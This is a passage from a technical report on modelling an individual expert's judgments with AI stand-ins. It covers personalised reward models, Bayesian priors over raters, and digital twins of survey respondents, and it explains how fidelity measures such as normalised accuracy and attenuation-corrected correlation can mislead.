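If a builder can afford 1,000 labels for the shared part, should they come from ten people or from several hundred? Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on new people. With m raters who each give n labels, the gap is, with high probability, at most

g/(3m) + √[ (g/(3m))² + 2g × (W/n + B)/m ]

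W is how much the model's error varies from item to item for one person, B is how much its average error varies between people, and g depends only on how certain the builder wants to be. Adding raters reduces every term, because each is divided by the number of raters, m, whereas increasing the number of labels per rater, n, reduces only W/n.

If W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, then (W/n + B)/m is 0.00104 for ten raters with 100 labels each. Unlimited labels from those ten people would lower it only to 0.00100, so past a certain point, another label from them adds almost no information about an eleventh person. With the same 1,000 labels spread over 100 raters, ten each, it is 0.00014.

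By this formula, the best plan for 1,000 labels is to collect one from each of 1,000 raters. That is hard to follow literally because one choice reveals very little about a rater's own weights. The bound also applies to people drawn at random from a population, whereas the funder cares about one particular person. The expert's weights have to come from her own labels, though other reviewers can supply the features.

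#### How many labels a new person needs

Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 ranked pairs were enough to adapt the model to a new person, with little improvement beyond that. Even with ten pairs, it predicted around 70% of a new person's choices.

But these people were artificial. The researchers defined 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created users who liked or disliked each one. These users never contradicted themselves, and their taste really was a weighted sum of those properties. Fitting a model to a reviewer who is inconsistent when tired, or who forgives a weak method only when the idea is very new, would probably take more than 30 labels.

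In a second test, publicly available reward models stood in for users. Each had been trained on real people's preferences, and the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. Given 50 labelled pairs from a reward model held out of training, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The advantage was less consistent than with the artificial users, perhaps because each reward model averages the preferences of many people.

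### A prior over people

Logistic regression on the new expert's labels treats every combination of weights as equally likely before fitting, but other people's weights show which combinations are common. Jadhav and colleagues use this information in the method that produced the photograph results above.

Their shared part starts with six vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Each model rates the photograph from 1 to 10, and the researchers record the probability it gives to every possible rating, along with some of its internal activity. These records and the output of three image encoders make up the 390 numbers. None of these models is trained further.

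The researchers then fit a separate set of weights to each of 219 other raters. The average of those sets, μ, describes the typical rater. Their covariance, Σ, describes how raters differ from the typical one and which differences go together. For a new person with ratings y of photographs whose numbers are in the table X, the estimated weights are

ŵ = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²)

where σ² is the residual variance. With no ratings, the terms with X disappear and ŵ equals μ, so the prediction is the typical rater's. Each rating then moves the weights towards the person's own. If the only feature is a constant that equals 1 for every photograph, the formula reduces to the shrinkage of leniency worked out above. The general version shrinks all 391 weights (one is for the constant) at the same time.

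The formula also uses correlations between weights. Suppose reviewers who especially like field experiments also tend to mark down pure theory. When the new expert gives a field experiment a high score, the formula raises her weight on field experiments and lowers her weight on theory, before she has scored any theoretical proposals. Her few ratings are therefore needed only to identify which of the known differences between people apply to her.

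Jadhav and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on artworks, and separately on the 50 photograph raters who agreed least with the crowd. The table shows the average rank correlation with a person's ratings of new images:

| Images and raters | Method | No ratings | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 200 raters | Own ratings only | – | .325 | .606 |
| | With the prior | .640 | .648 | .676 |
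| Photographs, 50 raters furthest from the crowd | Own ratings only | – | .246 | .464 |
| | With the prior | .457 | .473 | .524 |
| Artworks, 200 raters | Own ratings only | – | .265 | .554 |
| | With the prior | .421 | .532 | .627 |

For the 200 photograph raters, ten personal ratings raise the score of a model that has never encountered the person by just .008, to .648. Reporting only the .648 could easily suggest that ten labels had captured someone's taste, when nearly all of the score comes from other people's ratings. Personal ratings help much more with artworks, where tastes differ more. With 100 of them, the score rises by .206.

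For photographs, using a person's own ratings makes a small but real difference. When the researchers replaced a person's 100 ratings with those of other raters chosen at random, the correlation fell by .051. This is a version of the test suggested earlier for linear models.

Neural networks trained end to end on the same photograph collection still do better than Undertone, scoring .68 to .74 compared with .66 to .68 under the collection's original test procedure. Jadhav and colleagues think this is because the networks start from a better model of the average rater. If so, a builder may gain more from improving that model than from personalising it more cleverly.

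The prior also has to come from people who judged similar things. A prior learned from photographs and applied to artworks reached .430 with ten ratings, about .10 below one learned from artworks. A funder with few past reviewers in the expert's field therefore can't rely on a prior learned from reviewers in another field. The prior helps least for someone whose taste is unlike that of any earlier rater.

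### Comparing the methods

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team tends to test its own method on its own data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compares eight methods on the same three datasets. Two of the datasets are synthetic. In one, the "users" are personas with opposite tastes, such as for simple or expert-level answers, and in the other they are eight existing reward models. The third contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts, made by the five human annotators who had labelled the most.

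The most accurate method on all three learns a list of numbers for each user and trains on every choice twice, once with the user's list and once with a generic one. Separate models for each user came second, up to 6% behind. Separate models did poorly in Undertone, but here each user had thousands of labels. A much simpler method, which adds the user's code to the prompt so that the model can learn what it means, failed on the personas.

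On the five human annotators, almost every method performed about as well as the pooled model. Each annotator agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of items, which left little to personalise. The large gains were on synthetic users who never contradict themselves. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the funder's expert is a real person with a limited number of labels.

Averages can also hide poor results for a dissenter. One of the eight reward models standing in for users agreed with the majority on only 33% of items. A separate model captured this user's preferences, but the pooled model did not. The method with the best average only partly succeeded, because it draws on the majority this user usually disagrees with.

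Group preference optimisation worked best for new users. It trains a small network on many people to infer someone's preferences from a few examples. With 30 to 300 pairs from a new user, it came close to separate models trained on that user's full data. Reusing the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model. These results also come from the synthetic reward-model users.

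Fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences can damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that did well on tests of safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Training on synthetic users lowered its scores on those tests by up to 20%, while training on human annotators hardly changed them.

#### A benchmark of personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of what the user wanted from an answer and two candidate answers, one that meets those wishes and one written to ignore them. The best model in the April 2026 results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Newer models may well do better.

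We can learn very little about personalisation from this result, because the models in the main comparison received no information about the user and could only pick the answer that seemed better in general. Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance scores by an overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. The human checkers also rated the rejected answers slightly lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 or more for the others. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because it wrote both sets of answers.

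Accuracy fell when the researchers put a user's past questions directly into the prompt. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. Models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%. They were much smaller than Gemini, and the researchers had to adapt them because the benchmark has only one question per user.

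### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

The closest match to the funder's problem is judging philosophical arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected short texts that defend a position, and critiques of those texts, on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where nobody can look up the right answer. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on six specific qualities, such as clarity and how central the attacked point is. Even a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so labels are slow to collect.

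*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available language model, on a few hundred of these ratings. This is the separate-model approach, but the language model already contains a great deal of information about arguments from its earlier training, so the expert's labels only need to change how it uses that information.

The judge answers with a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers read off the probability of each digit and take the average as the rating. They could have trained this average to match the expert's rating, but a model can produce an average of 5 by splitting its probability between 1 and 9. They instead gave it a target for the whole distribution, a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

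q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2s²)

Here y is the expert's rating on the digit scale, k is a digit and s is the width of the curve. If y is 6 and s is 1, the target puts about 40% on 6, 24% each on 5 and 7, and 5% each on 4 and 8. Training minimises −Σ q(k) log p(k), where q(k) is the target probability of digit k and p(k) is the model's. An answer of 7 is penalised much less than an answer of 1, which makes sense because the expert's own rating is uncertain.

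The researchers measured error by comparing critiques of the same position two at a time. If the judge puts a pair in the same order as the expert, the error is zero. Otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7. Error on new critiques fell on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. On one split, it fell from .111 to .076 after three passes through 343 training critiques. Twelve passes through only 262 critiques reduced it to .053. The researchers ran the longer training on that split alone, so the .053 may not be typical.

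Most of the improvement came from weak critiques that the original model had overrated. One test set contained 58 critiques that a language model had written and the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none that high. The improvement held on reworded critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised the style of bad ones.

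#### Whose judgment it learned

The judge is probably close to a stand-in for Emery Cooper, although the researchers don't name the person they call "our human expert". Six people rated critiques for the original version of the dataset, but Cooper rated 946 of the 951, and she and her colleagues ranked language models by their agreement with her ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a version with 763 critiques, each rated by one reference rater.

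The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, and the public leaderboard now compares models with the experts' average. Those totals mean that more than half of the critiques have only one rating, so the average is often just one expert's rating.

Cooper's ratings reflect more than her own first impressions. When experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the critique and could add a revised rating. Cooper also rechecked the cases where she differed most from the best language models. Both steps probably removed mistakes, but may also have removed some of what was particular to her judgment.

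It is also unclear how much of the improvement is specific to Cooper. Any careful philosopher would reject many of the critiques she rates near zero. In one example from the dataset, three experts gave a bad critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and .05 and a good one .95, 1 and 1. Learning to reject the bad one improves a model of any of them. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated at least 206 of the same critiques in the original version, and those they disagree on would be a much better test of whether the judge has learned Cooper's standards or just the difference between a good argument and a bad one.

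## Measuring fidelity against the person's own consistency

Suppose a developer tells the funder that a stand-in for its expert is 75% accurate. This could mean that the stand-in gives her exact score three times in four, or only that its scores tend to be close to hers. Several of the studies below measure closeness:

accuracy = 1 − average miss / width of the scale

A scale from 1 to 5 has a width of 4, so an average miss of one point gives an accuracy of .75.

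That accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose the expert gave a 3 to 80 of her 200 proposals, a 2 to 40, a 4 to 40, a 1 to 20 and a 5 to 20. A program that always answers 3 without reading the proposals matches her exact score only 40% of the time. But it misses by an average of 0.8 points, so the formula gives it an accuracy of .80, higher than that of the developer's stand-in.

### What to compare the figure with

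| Comparison | What it tells the funder |
|---|---|
| Random answers | How much accuracy comes free with the scale |
| The crowd's answer | Whether the stand-in adds anything to what most reviewers would say |
| The expert's most frequent score | Whether the stand-in responds to the proposal at all |
| The same model with someone else's scores | Whether her own data made a difference |
| Her own scores on a second reading | How much of her judgment is stable enough to predict |

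Always predicting the expert's most frequent score is an easy baseline to overlook, and the models in *PERSONAJUDGE* failed to beat it. Survey studies rarely include this baseline because it only makes sense when a person uses the same scale for every item, and each survey question has its own answer options.

Jadhav and colleagues swapped in other people's ratings in their photograph study. Survey researchers more often use a weaker version of this test, giving the model only a person's age, sex and similar details, or no personal information at all.

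### Why 1.0 is not the ceiling

To allow for a person's inconsistency, researchers often report normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's self-consistency

If the stand-in matches 75% of the expert's scores and she repeats 80% of them, its normalised accuracy is .94 (.75/.80). A value of 1.0 means that the model predicts her answers as well as her own earlier answers do, and a model can score higher than that.

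Suppose the expert could judge the same borderline proposal many times without remembering it, and would vote to fund it 80% of the time. Two of her votes agree if both are yes (.8 × .8 = .64) or both are no (.2 × .2 = .04), so she agrees with herself 68% of the time. A model that always predicts yes matches her vote 80% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by her self-agreement gives a normalised accuracy of .80 / .68 = 1.18.

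The model matches her votes more often than she repeats them because it always gives her most likely answer, whereas her second vote is as noisy as her first. With two options, the ratio of its accuracy to her consistency can reach 1.21, and with more options it can go higher. If she gives a proposal a 3 half the time and a 2 or a 4 a quarter of the time each, she repeats her score 37.5% of the time. A model that always predicts 3 is right 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1.33.

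The ratio also depends on how the funder measures self-consistency. If the expert rescores proposals too soon, she may remember her earlier scores, which raises her self-consistency and makes the model look worse. Waiting many months has the opposite effect, because her judgments drift.

The number of proposals she rescores also affects how precise the estimate of her consistency is. If she rescores 50 proposals and gives 40 of them the same score as before, the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The normalised accuracy of a stand-in that is 75% accurate could then range from about 0.82 to 1.09.

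### The ceiling for correlations

When the expert gives scores, the funder can have her score the same proposals twice and correlate the two sets of scores. If this test-retest correlation is .70 and the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, 70% of the variance in her scores comes from stable sources, such as item quality and personal match, and 30% is occasion noise.

A perfect stand-in predicts the lasting part of her scores without noise. Its correlation with one set of her scores is the standard deviation of the lasting part divided by that of the scores, or √.70 = .84. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) states the general rule from classical test theory that the correlation between an observed score and the true score is the square root of the test's reliability.

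If the model's own output varies from run to run, the ceiling falls to

highest possible correlation = √(person's reliability × model's reliability)

If the expert's judgments have a reliability of .70 and the model's .81, the ceiling on the correlation between them is .75, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling, a step called the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be if neither set of judgments contained noise.

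A ceiling for one person has to come from that person's repeated judgments. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* predicts the average rating of 25 people who judged how authentic images looked, so its ceiling comes from repeatedly splitting the 25 into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. That is the right ceiling for a pooled model, but it doesn't measure how consistent any one of the 25 was.

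### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a model, usually a language model, that uses detailed information about one person to answer questions as that person would. Much of the evidence on fidelity relative to self-consistency comes from studies of digital twins, but these twins imitate survey respondents, not experts. Respondents mostly answer short questions about their own lives and opinions, while a grant reviewer reads a long document and applies professional standards. The twins also usually learn from a person's answers to other kinds of questions, rather than from 200 earlier judgments of the same kind. The studies are therefore more useful for choosing measures than for estimating how well a model could stand in for a reviewer.

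For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

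The researchers simulated each person by putting the interview, the survey answers or both into a language model's prompt, leaving out the answer to be predicted. They first used GPT-4o, then repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 for a 2026 revision. The table shows how often the newer simulations exactly matched the person's answer on 150 GSS questions. The last column places each method on a scale from the crowd's answer (0%) to the person's own consistency (100%).

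| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from crowd to self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | .44 | – |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | .75 | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | .76 | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | .87 | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | .92 | 67% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | .95 | 79% |
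| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer achieves a normalised accuracy of .75, so a figure like .87 makes the simulation seem to capture more about the individual than it does. The last column, which is easier to interpret, shows that the interview brings the simulation halfway from that baseline to the person's own consistency, while demographic details barely help.

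The project's best-known figures are GPT-4o's older scores of .83 from interviews and .86 from interviews and surveys together. From demographics alone, GPT-4o reached .71 (.74 in an earlier version of the study). In raw terms, the .71 is 56.2%, which is worse than giving everyone the sample's most common answer.

Personal information made the simulations more like the individual. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran the newer model with no information about the person. The simulation based on demographics agreed with this generic version 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey agreed with the generic version 64% of the time and with the real person 73%.

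Each ratio in the table is one average divided by another. Park and colleagues instead calculate a ratio for each person and then average the ratios, which hardly changes the GSS results but can distort results based on correlations. On the personality questionnaire, the best simulations' answers correlated .86 on average with the person's answers, and the person's two sets of answers correlated .95 on average with each other. Dividing these gives .91, but the average of the individual ratios is 1.00. A few inconsistent people can push up the average of the ratios. If someone's own answers correlate .30 over two weeks and the simulation reaches .60, that person's ratio is 2.

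The attenuation formula avoids this problem. On GSS questions with ordered answers, people's answers two weeks apart correlated at .76, so the ceiling for a noise-free model is √.76 = .87. The best simulations reached .64, or .74 after correction for noise on both sides, which is still well short of a perfect correlation.

#### Twin-2K-500

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. They gave most of each person's answers to GPT-4.1-mini and tested it on 88 other questions, from 16 classic experiments on decision-making and a survey about prices. Participants answered those 88 questions again about two weeks after the third round of questions.

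The twins' accuracy under the closeness formula was .717, compared with .592 for random answers and .817 for the participants' own second answers. Toubia and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of .88, but random answers would get .72 on the same measure. The twins' accuracy was only 56% of the way from the random score to the participants' own.

The twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people. In one experiment, participants could take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu with a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Twins can therefore have respectable average accuracy and still decide in systematically different ways from people.

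### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) brought the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. It also tested the same model, GPT-4.1, in two other conditions, one with only 14 demographic facts about each person and one with no personal information.

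| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | .629 | .001 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| Demographics | .746 | .145 |
| All earlier answers | .748 | .197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to their demographics barely improved accuracy, and the .002 difference could easily be chance. The correlation improved, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Newer models available at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not change the overall result.

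People's inconsistency alone can't explain such a low correlation. If their answers to the new questions had a test-retest correlation of only .50, a perfect twin's answers could still reach a correlation of .71 with them.

The interviews and surveys probably helped so much more in Park's study partly because its test questions were closer to the information in the prompt. A simulation predicting one GSS answer had access to the person's other GSS answers, including those on related questions. In a check with GPT-4o on 100 people, removing the whole block of related questions lowered the accuracy of the survey-based simulation from 64% to 60%. This gives funders a reason to test a stand-in on the kinds of proposals it will be used to score, including those on topics missing from the expert's past scores.

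Results from other survey data fit this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was .788, and the best correlation across people was .590, three times the correlation in Peng's study. The survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer can often be predicted from another.

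*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six other language models. Accuracy was again between .678 and .720, but correlations across people were mostly below .30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins also tended to underestimate high answers and overestimate low ones.

In a separate test on personality questions, richer information about a person improved the twins' answers. Even then, the twins failed every test of metric invariance, which checks whether each question is as strongly linked to the underlying trait in twins as in people. A trait score from a twin therefore may not mean the same thing as one from a person.

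### How the same twins can be accurate and correlate weakly

Accuracy measures how close the answers are, while correlation measures whether high answers go with high answers and low with low. Here are two stand-ins for an expert who has scored four proposals:

| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Cautious stand-in | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | .875 | none |
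| Generous stand-in | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | .75 | 1.0 |

The cautious stand-in is more accurate, but the funder can't use it to learn which proposal the expert prefers, because its answers contain no information about the differences between proposals. No adjustment to its scores can fix that. The generous stand-in ranks the proposals perfectly but always scores them one point too high. The funder can discover this error from a few of the expert's own scores, and subtracting a point then makes the stand-in match her exactly.

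Actual digital twins are often closer to the cautious stand-in. In Peng's study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, giving the twins each person's full set of answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from .105 to .555 but accuracy only from .892 to .907. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that letting the model reason before answering improved correlation without changing accuracy.

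Zhang and Ma tried to correct the twins' answers afterwards. Adjusting each question's average removed most of the difference between twins' and people's average trait scores, but hardly changed the correlations on individual questions. Forcing the twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's weakened those correlations.

Even a good model's scores will vary less than the expert's. If 30% of the variance in her scores is noise, a perfect stand-in's scores have only √.70 = .84 of her standard deviation. Adding random variation would bring the spread closer to hers but make the predictions worse. Too little spread is a problem when the missing variation is part of her lasting judgment.

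### A correlation across what?

A correlation can also mislead if it is calculated across the wrong set of values. On the economic games, Park and colleagues first correlated each person's five choices with the simulation's five choices. The normalised correlation for interview-based simulations was .66 with GPT-4o and .48 with Opus 5.5. This measure mostly reflects how well a model predicts in which games people tend to give more, which it can do without any information about the individual.

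The researchers then took each game separately and checked whether the simulation predicted which people gave more than others. The ranking of the methods reversed:

| Opus 5.5 simulation | Across games, within each person | Across people, within each game |
|---|---|---|
| From demographics | .56 | .04 |
| From interview and survey | .45 | .11 |
| The same people two weeks later | .90 | .44 |

Rich personal information made the simulations look worse by one measure and better by the other, though .11 is still very low.

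A test of a stand-in for one expert can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 50% of the variance in her scores comes from item quality, 20% from personal match and 30% from noise. Her leniency adds no variance because it is the same for every proposal. Her test-retest correlation is then .50 + .20 = .70. A perfect pooled model, which contains no information about her, has a correlation of √.50 = .71 with her scores. Dividing that by her test-retest correlation gives 1.01, so the model appears to match her own consistency.

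To remove this advantage, the funder can subtract the crowd's average score for each proposal from both the expert's score and the stand-in's, and then correlate the differences. The pooled model always predicts the crowd's average, so its differences are all zero. A perfect stand-in would still capture the personal match, which makes up .20 of the remaining .50 of variance, so its correlation would be √(.20 / .50) = .63. This is the fairest simple test of whether a model has learned what is particular to the expert, although it requires other reviewers' scores for the same proposals.

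### Which measure for which use

| What the user wants | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions at a cut-off | Share of matching decisions | Her more common decision every time; her own repeated decisions |
| A ranking of proposals | Correlation across proposals | A pooled model; the square root of her test-retest correlation |
| The expert's view where it differs from her colleagues' | Correlation of differences from the crowd | Zero; the ceiling for those differences |
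| The average opinion of a group | Gap between the averages | The error from asking a small sample of people |
| How divided a group is | Spread across people | The spread among real people |

A model can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another. In Peng's study, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the people's average answer. By the study's calculation, that is about as accurate as asking ten people, which might be enough for a rough first look at public opinion. But the same twins were poor at predicting any particular person's answers.

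High fidelity also doesn't show how many human judgments a user can do without. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) criticises existing twin benchmarks on this point, because they mainly test whether a twin predicts withheld answers or reproduces patterns of behaviour. A funder would need to check directly whether it can make equally good decisions with fewer of the expert's scores by adding the stand-in's.

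When the cut-off is near the top of the scale, the average error over all proposals can hide the errors that matter. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each author. They measured errors separately for people with low, middling and high scores on each trait, and compared these with the errors in answers drawn from the general population's scores and in answers the models gave without seeing any posts.

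The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better with people near the middle of a trait than with those at the extremes, where predictions often stayed close to average or were good at one end and bad at the other. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but the test is still useful. A funder that pays only for proposals the expert would give a 5 should check the stand-in's errors on those proposals separately. If she gave a 5 to only 20 of the 200, a stand-in that never gives a 5 would fund nothing but still match her on 90% of decisions.

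## What the model learns of an expert's particular standards and focus

A stand-in that never gives a 5 hasn't learned how good a proposal must be before this expert calls it excellent. It may also have missed which aspects of a proposal matter most to her, and when she will disagree with the majority. A model can learn something about her standards from a handful of her scores. Her priorities and disagreements are harder to learn, and the evidence that stand-ins capture them is weaker.

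### How high the expert sets the bar

A language model that has seen none of the expert's scores applies its own standard. When a panel of models scored essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), their average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. Correlation doesn't reveal these differences in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the models' averages were spread over 219 points, yet their correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56. A model's strictness also varied with the quality of the essay, so adjusting all its scores by the same amount would not fully correct them.

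*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples of an expert's scores can change the standard a model applies. Its dataset, PBIG-DATA, contains 3,109 expert scores of 307 AI-generated product ideas, each based on a patent. The experts had at least five years' experience in language technology, computer science or materials chemistry. They scored each idea on up to six dimensions, using a rubric that described every level of the scale.

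The raters agreed little even with the rubric. Hirota and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was close to zero or negative for most dimensions, although it reached .33 and .46 for innovativeness in two of the three fields.

Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed more on which ideas were in the better half. The measure was the number of ideas in both experts' better halves divided by the number in either. Two experts who picked halves at random would score about .33, and some of the reported values are between .33 and .43, so those values are weak evidence that the experts shared a view of which ideas were good.

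Comparing two kinds of prompt gives better evidence that the disagreement isn't all noise. Both kinds contained up to nine ideas from the same field, scored on the same dimension. One kind used only the target expert's scores, and the other used scores from different experts. The table shows two measures of how well the resulting judges matched the target expert. The first, for Qwen3 judges given nine examples, is the share of ideas in the expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half, which would be about .50 by chance. The second, for judges based on GPT-5 mini, is alpha.

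| Dimension | Top-half overlap, others' scores | Top-half overlap, own scores | Alpha, others' scores | Alpha, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | .594 | .638 | −.083 | .084 |
| Technical validity | .455 | .621 | −.042 | −.012 |
| Innovativeness | .681 | .560 | .235 | .233 |
| Competitive advantage | .660 | .638 | −.028 | −.119 |
| Need validity | .611 | .619 | .189 | .404 |
| Market size | .486 | .667 | .048 | .257 |

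The expert's own scores helped most on market size, where both measures improved by about .2. They did not help on innovativeness or competitive advantage. The experts agreed somewhat about innovativeness, so other people's scores may have been nearly as informative as the expert's own. The experts did not agree about competitive advantage, but nine examples were apparently too few to show what each expert was looking for.

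The two measures also help separate how strictly an expert scores from which ideas she prefers. If a judge scores every idea one level too high, alpha falls but the top-half overlap doesn't change. On need validity, the expert's own scores raised alpha by .215 and the overlap by only .008, as one would expect if the judge had mostly learned how strict the expert was. The experts' average scores differed especially widely on need validity and market size, so there were large differences in strictness for a judge to learn. This reading is tentative because different models produced the two sets of figures, and because a stricter overlap measure did rise on need validity, from .483 to .574.

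In one case that Hirota and colleagues describe, the idea was to use a patented method for customising screens in electronic medical records, so that staff in different roles would see different things. The expert gave it a 2 for innovativeness, which the rubric defines as a known use that nobody has fully explored. The judge given the expert's own past scores also gave it a 2, while the judge given other experts' scores gave it a 4, the level for surprising and novel ideas. Both judges described the idea similarly, as a plausible extension that is not yet common, so they differed mainly over how much novelty deserves a 4. But the expert's own scores brought no average gain on innovativeness, so this case doesn't show how often they help.

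Judges of chatbot replies must also decide how different two replies must be before one counts as better. The annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* answered "neutral" in 44% of comparisons about harmlessness and 31% of those about helpfulness. Without examples, the four language models that He and colleagues tested answered "neutral" at most 4% of the time. Examples from the target annotator raised this to between 10% and 20%, still far below the annotators' own rates.

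The design of the prompts may explain part of the shortfall. When the model was predicting whether the annotator had a preference, He and colleagues gave it equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples wherever possible. The examples therefore didn't show that one annotator chose neutral most of the time and another almost never did. A funder should choose examples that reflect how often the expert gives each score, or state those frequencies in the prompt.

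### What the expert pays attention to

Two reviewers may disagree about a proposal because they notice different things in it, or because they notice the same things but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They asked seven people to compare pairs of AI answers overall and on individual attributes, such as clarity or level of detail. On 21 pairs chosen because language models disagreed about them, two people picked the same overall winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons.

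Language models showed the same pattern. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. But all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

If experts differ mainly in their priorities, a stand-in can use one shared description of each proposal and learn only the expert's weights, as the reward-feature models described earlier do. Cao and colleagues tested this by fixing each model's judgments of 87 attributes and fitting new weights to the preferences in 17 datasets. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four models in a direct comparison, with gains of 1.7 to 4.1 points. With 32 labels, it improved only two of the four. These results show that weights are easier to learn than a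 whole new way of judging, but because the labels came from whole datasets, they don't show that weights can capture an individual expert's priorities.

Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Models that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. An expert reviewing a grant may notice a flaw in its method that her colleagues miss, and reweighting a shared list of attributes would not reproduce that.

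Even when people consider the same aspects, one person may count as a fault what most others count as a merit. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, examined how common such reversals are, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The study compared a model in which people could differ only in how much they cared about each aspect with a more flexible one that also allowed reversals. If the flexible model predicts new people's judgments better, some of those people probably do have reversed preferences.

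For faces, the flexible model generally improved predictions little or not at all. It did better for artworks, where 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the main dimension, from abstract to figurative. Such reversals were much rarer when a different group rated the same artworks, so they depend on who is judging as well as on what they are judging. Low agreement alone doesn't imply reversals, since people agreed least about jokes, yet allowing reversals barely improved the predictions for them.

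This helps explain why personal ratings added so much more for artworks than for photographs in the study by Jadhav and colleagues, which used the same collection of artworks. It also shows that starting from the average person is riskiest when the expert's standards differ from most people's. If most reviewers reward ambition and the funder's expert distrusts it, the model will overrate ambition until it has enough of her labels. Higashi found that 10 to 20 judgments were enough to improve predictions for an individual, but none of the datasets involved expert review, where each judgment takes much longer and depends on more factors.

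### Some experts and some questions are much harder

Lin and colleagues built stand-ins for nine experts who had scored ideas of the same kind as those in PBIG-DATA. They used a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. Besides prompting and fine-tuning, they tried model editing, which changes selected weights to insert specific knowledge while disturbing the rest of the model as little as possible. Researchers usually use model editing to correct facts, but here they used it to insert each expert's way of scoring and information about their professional background.

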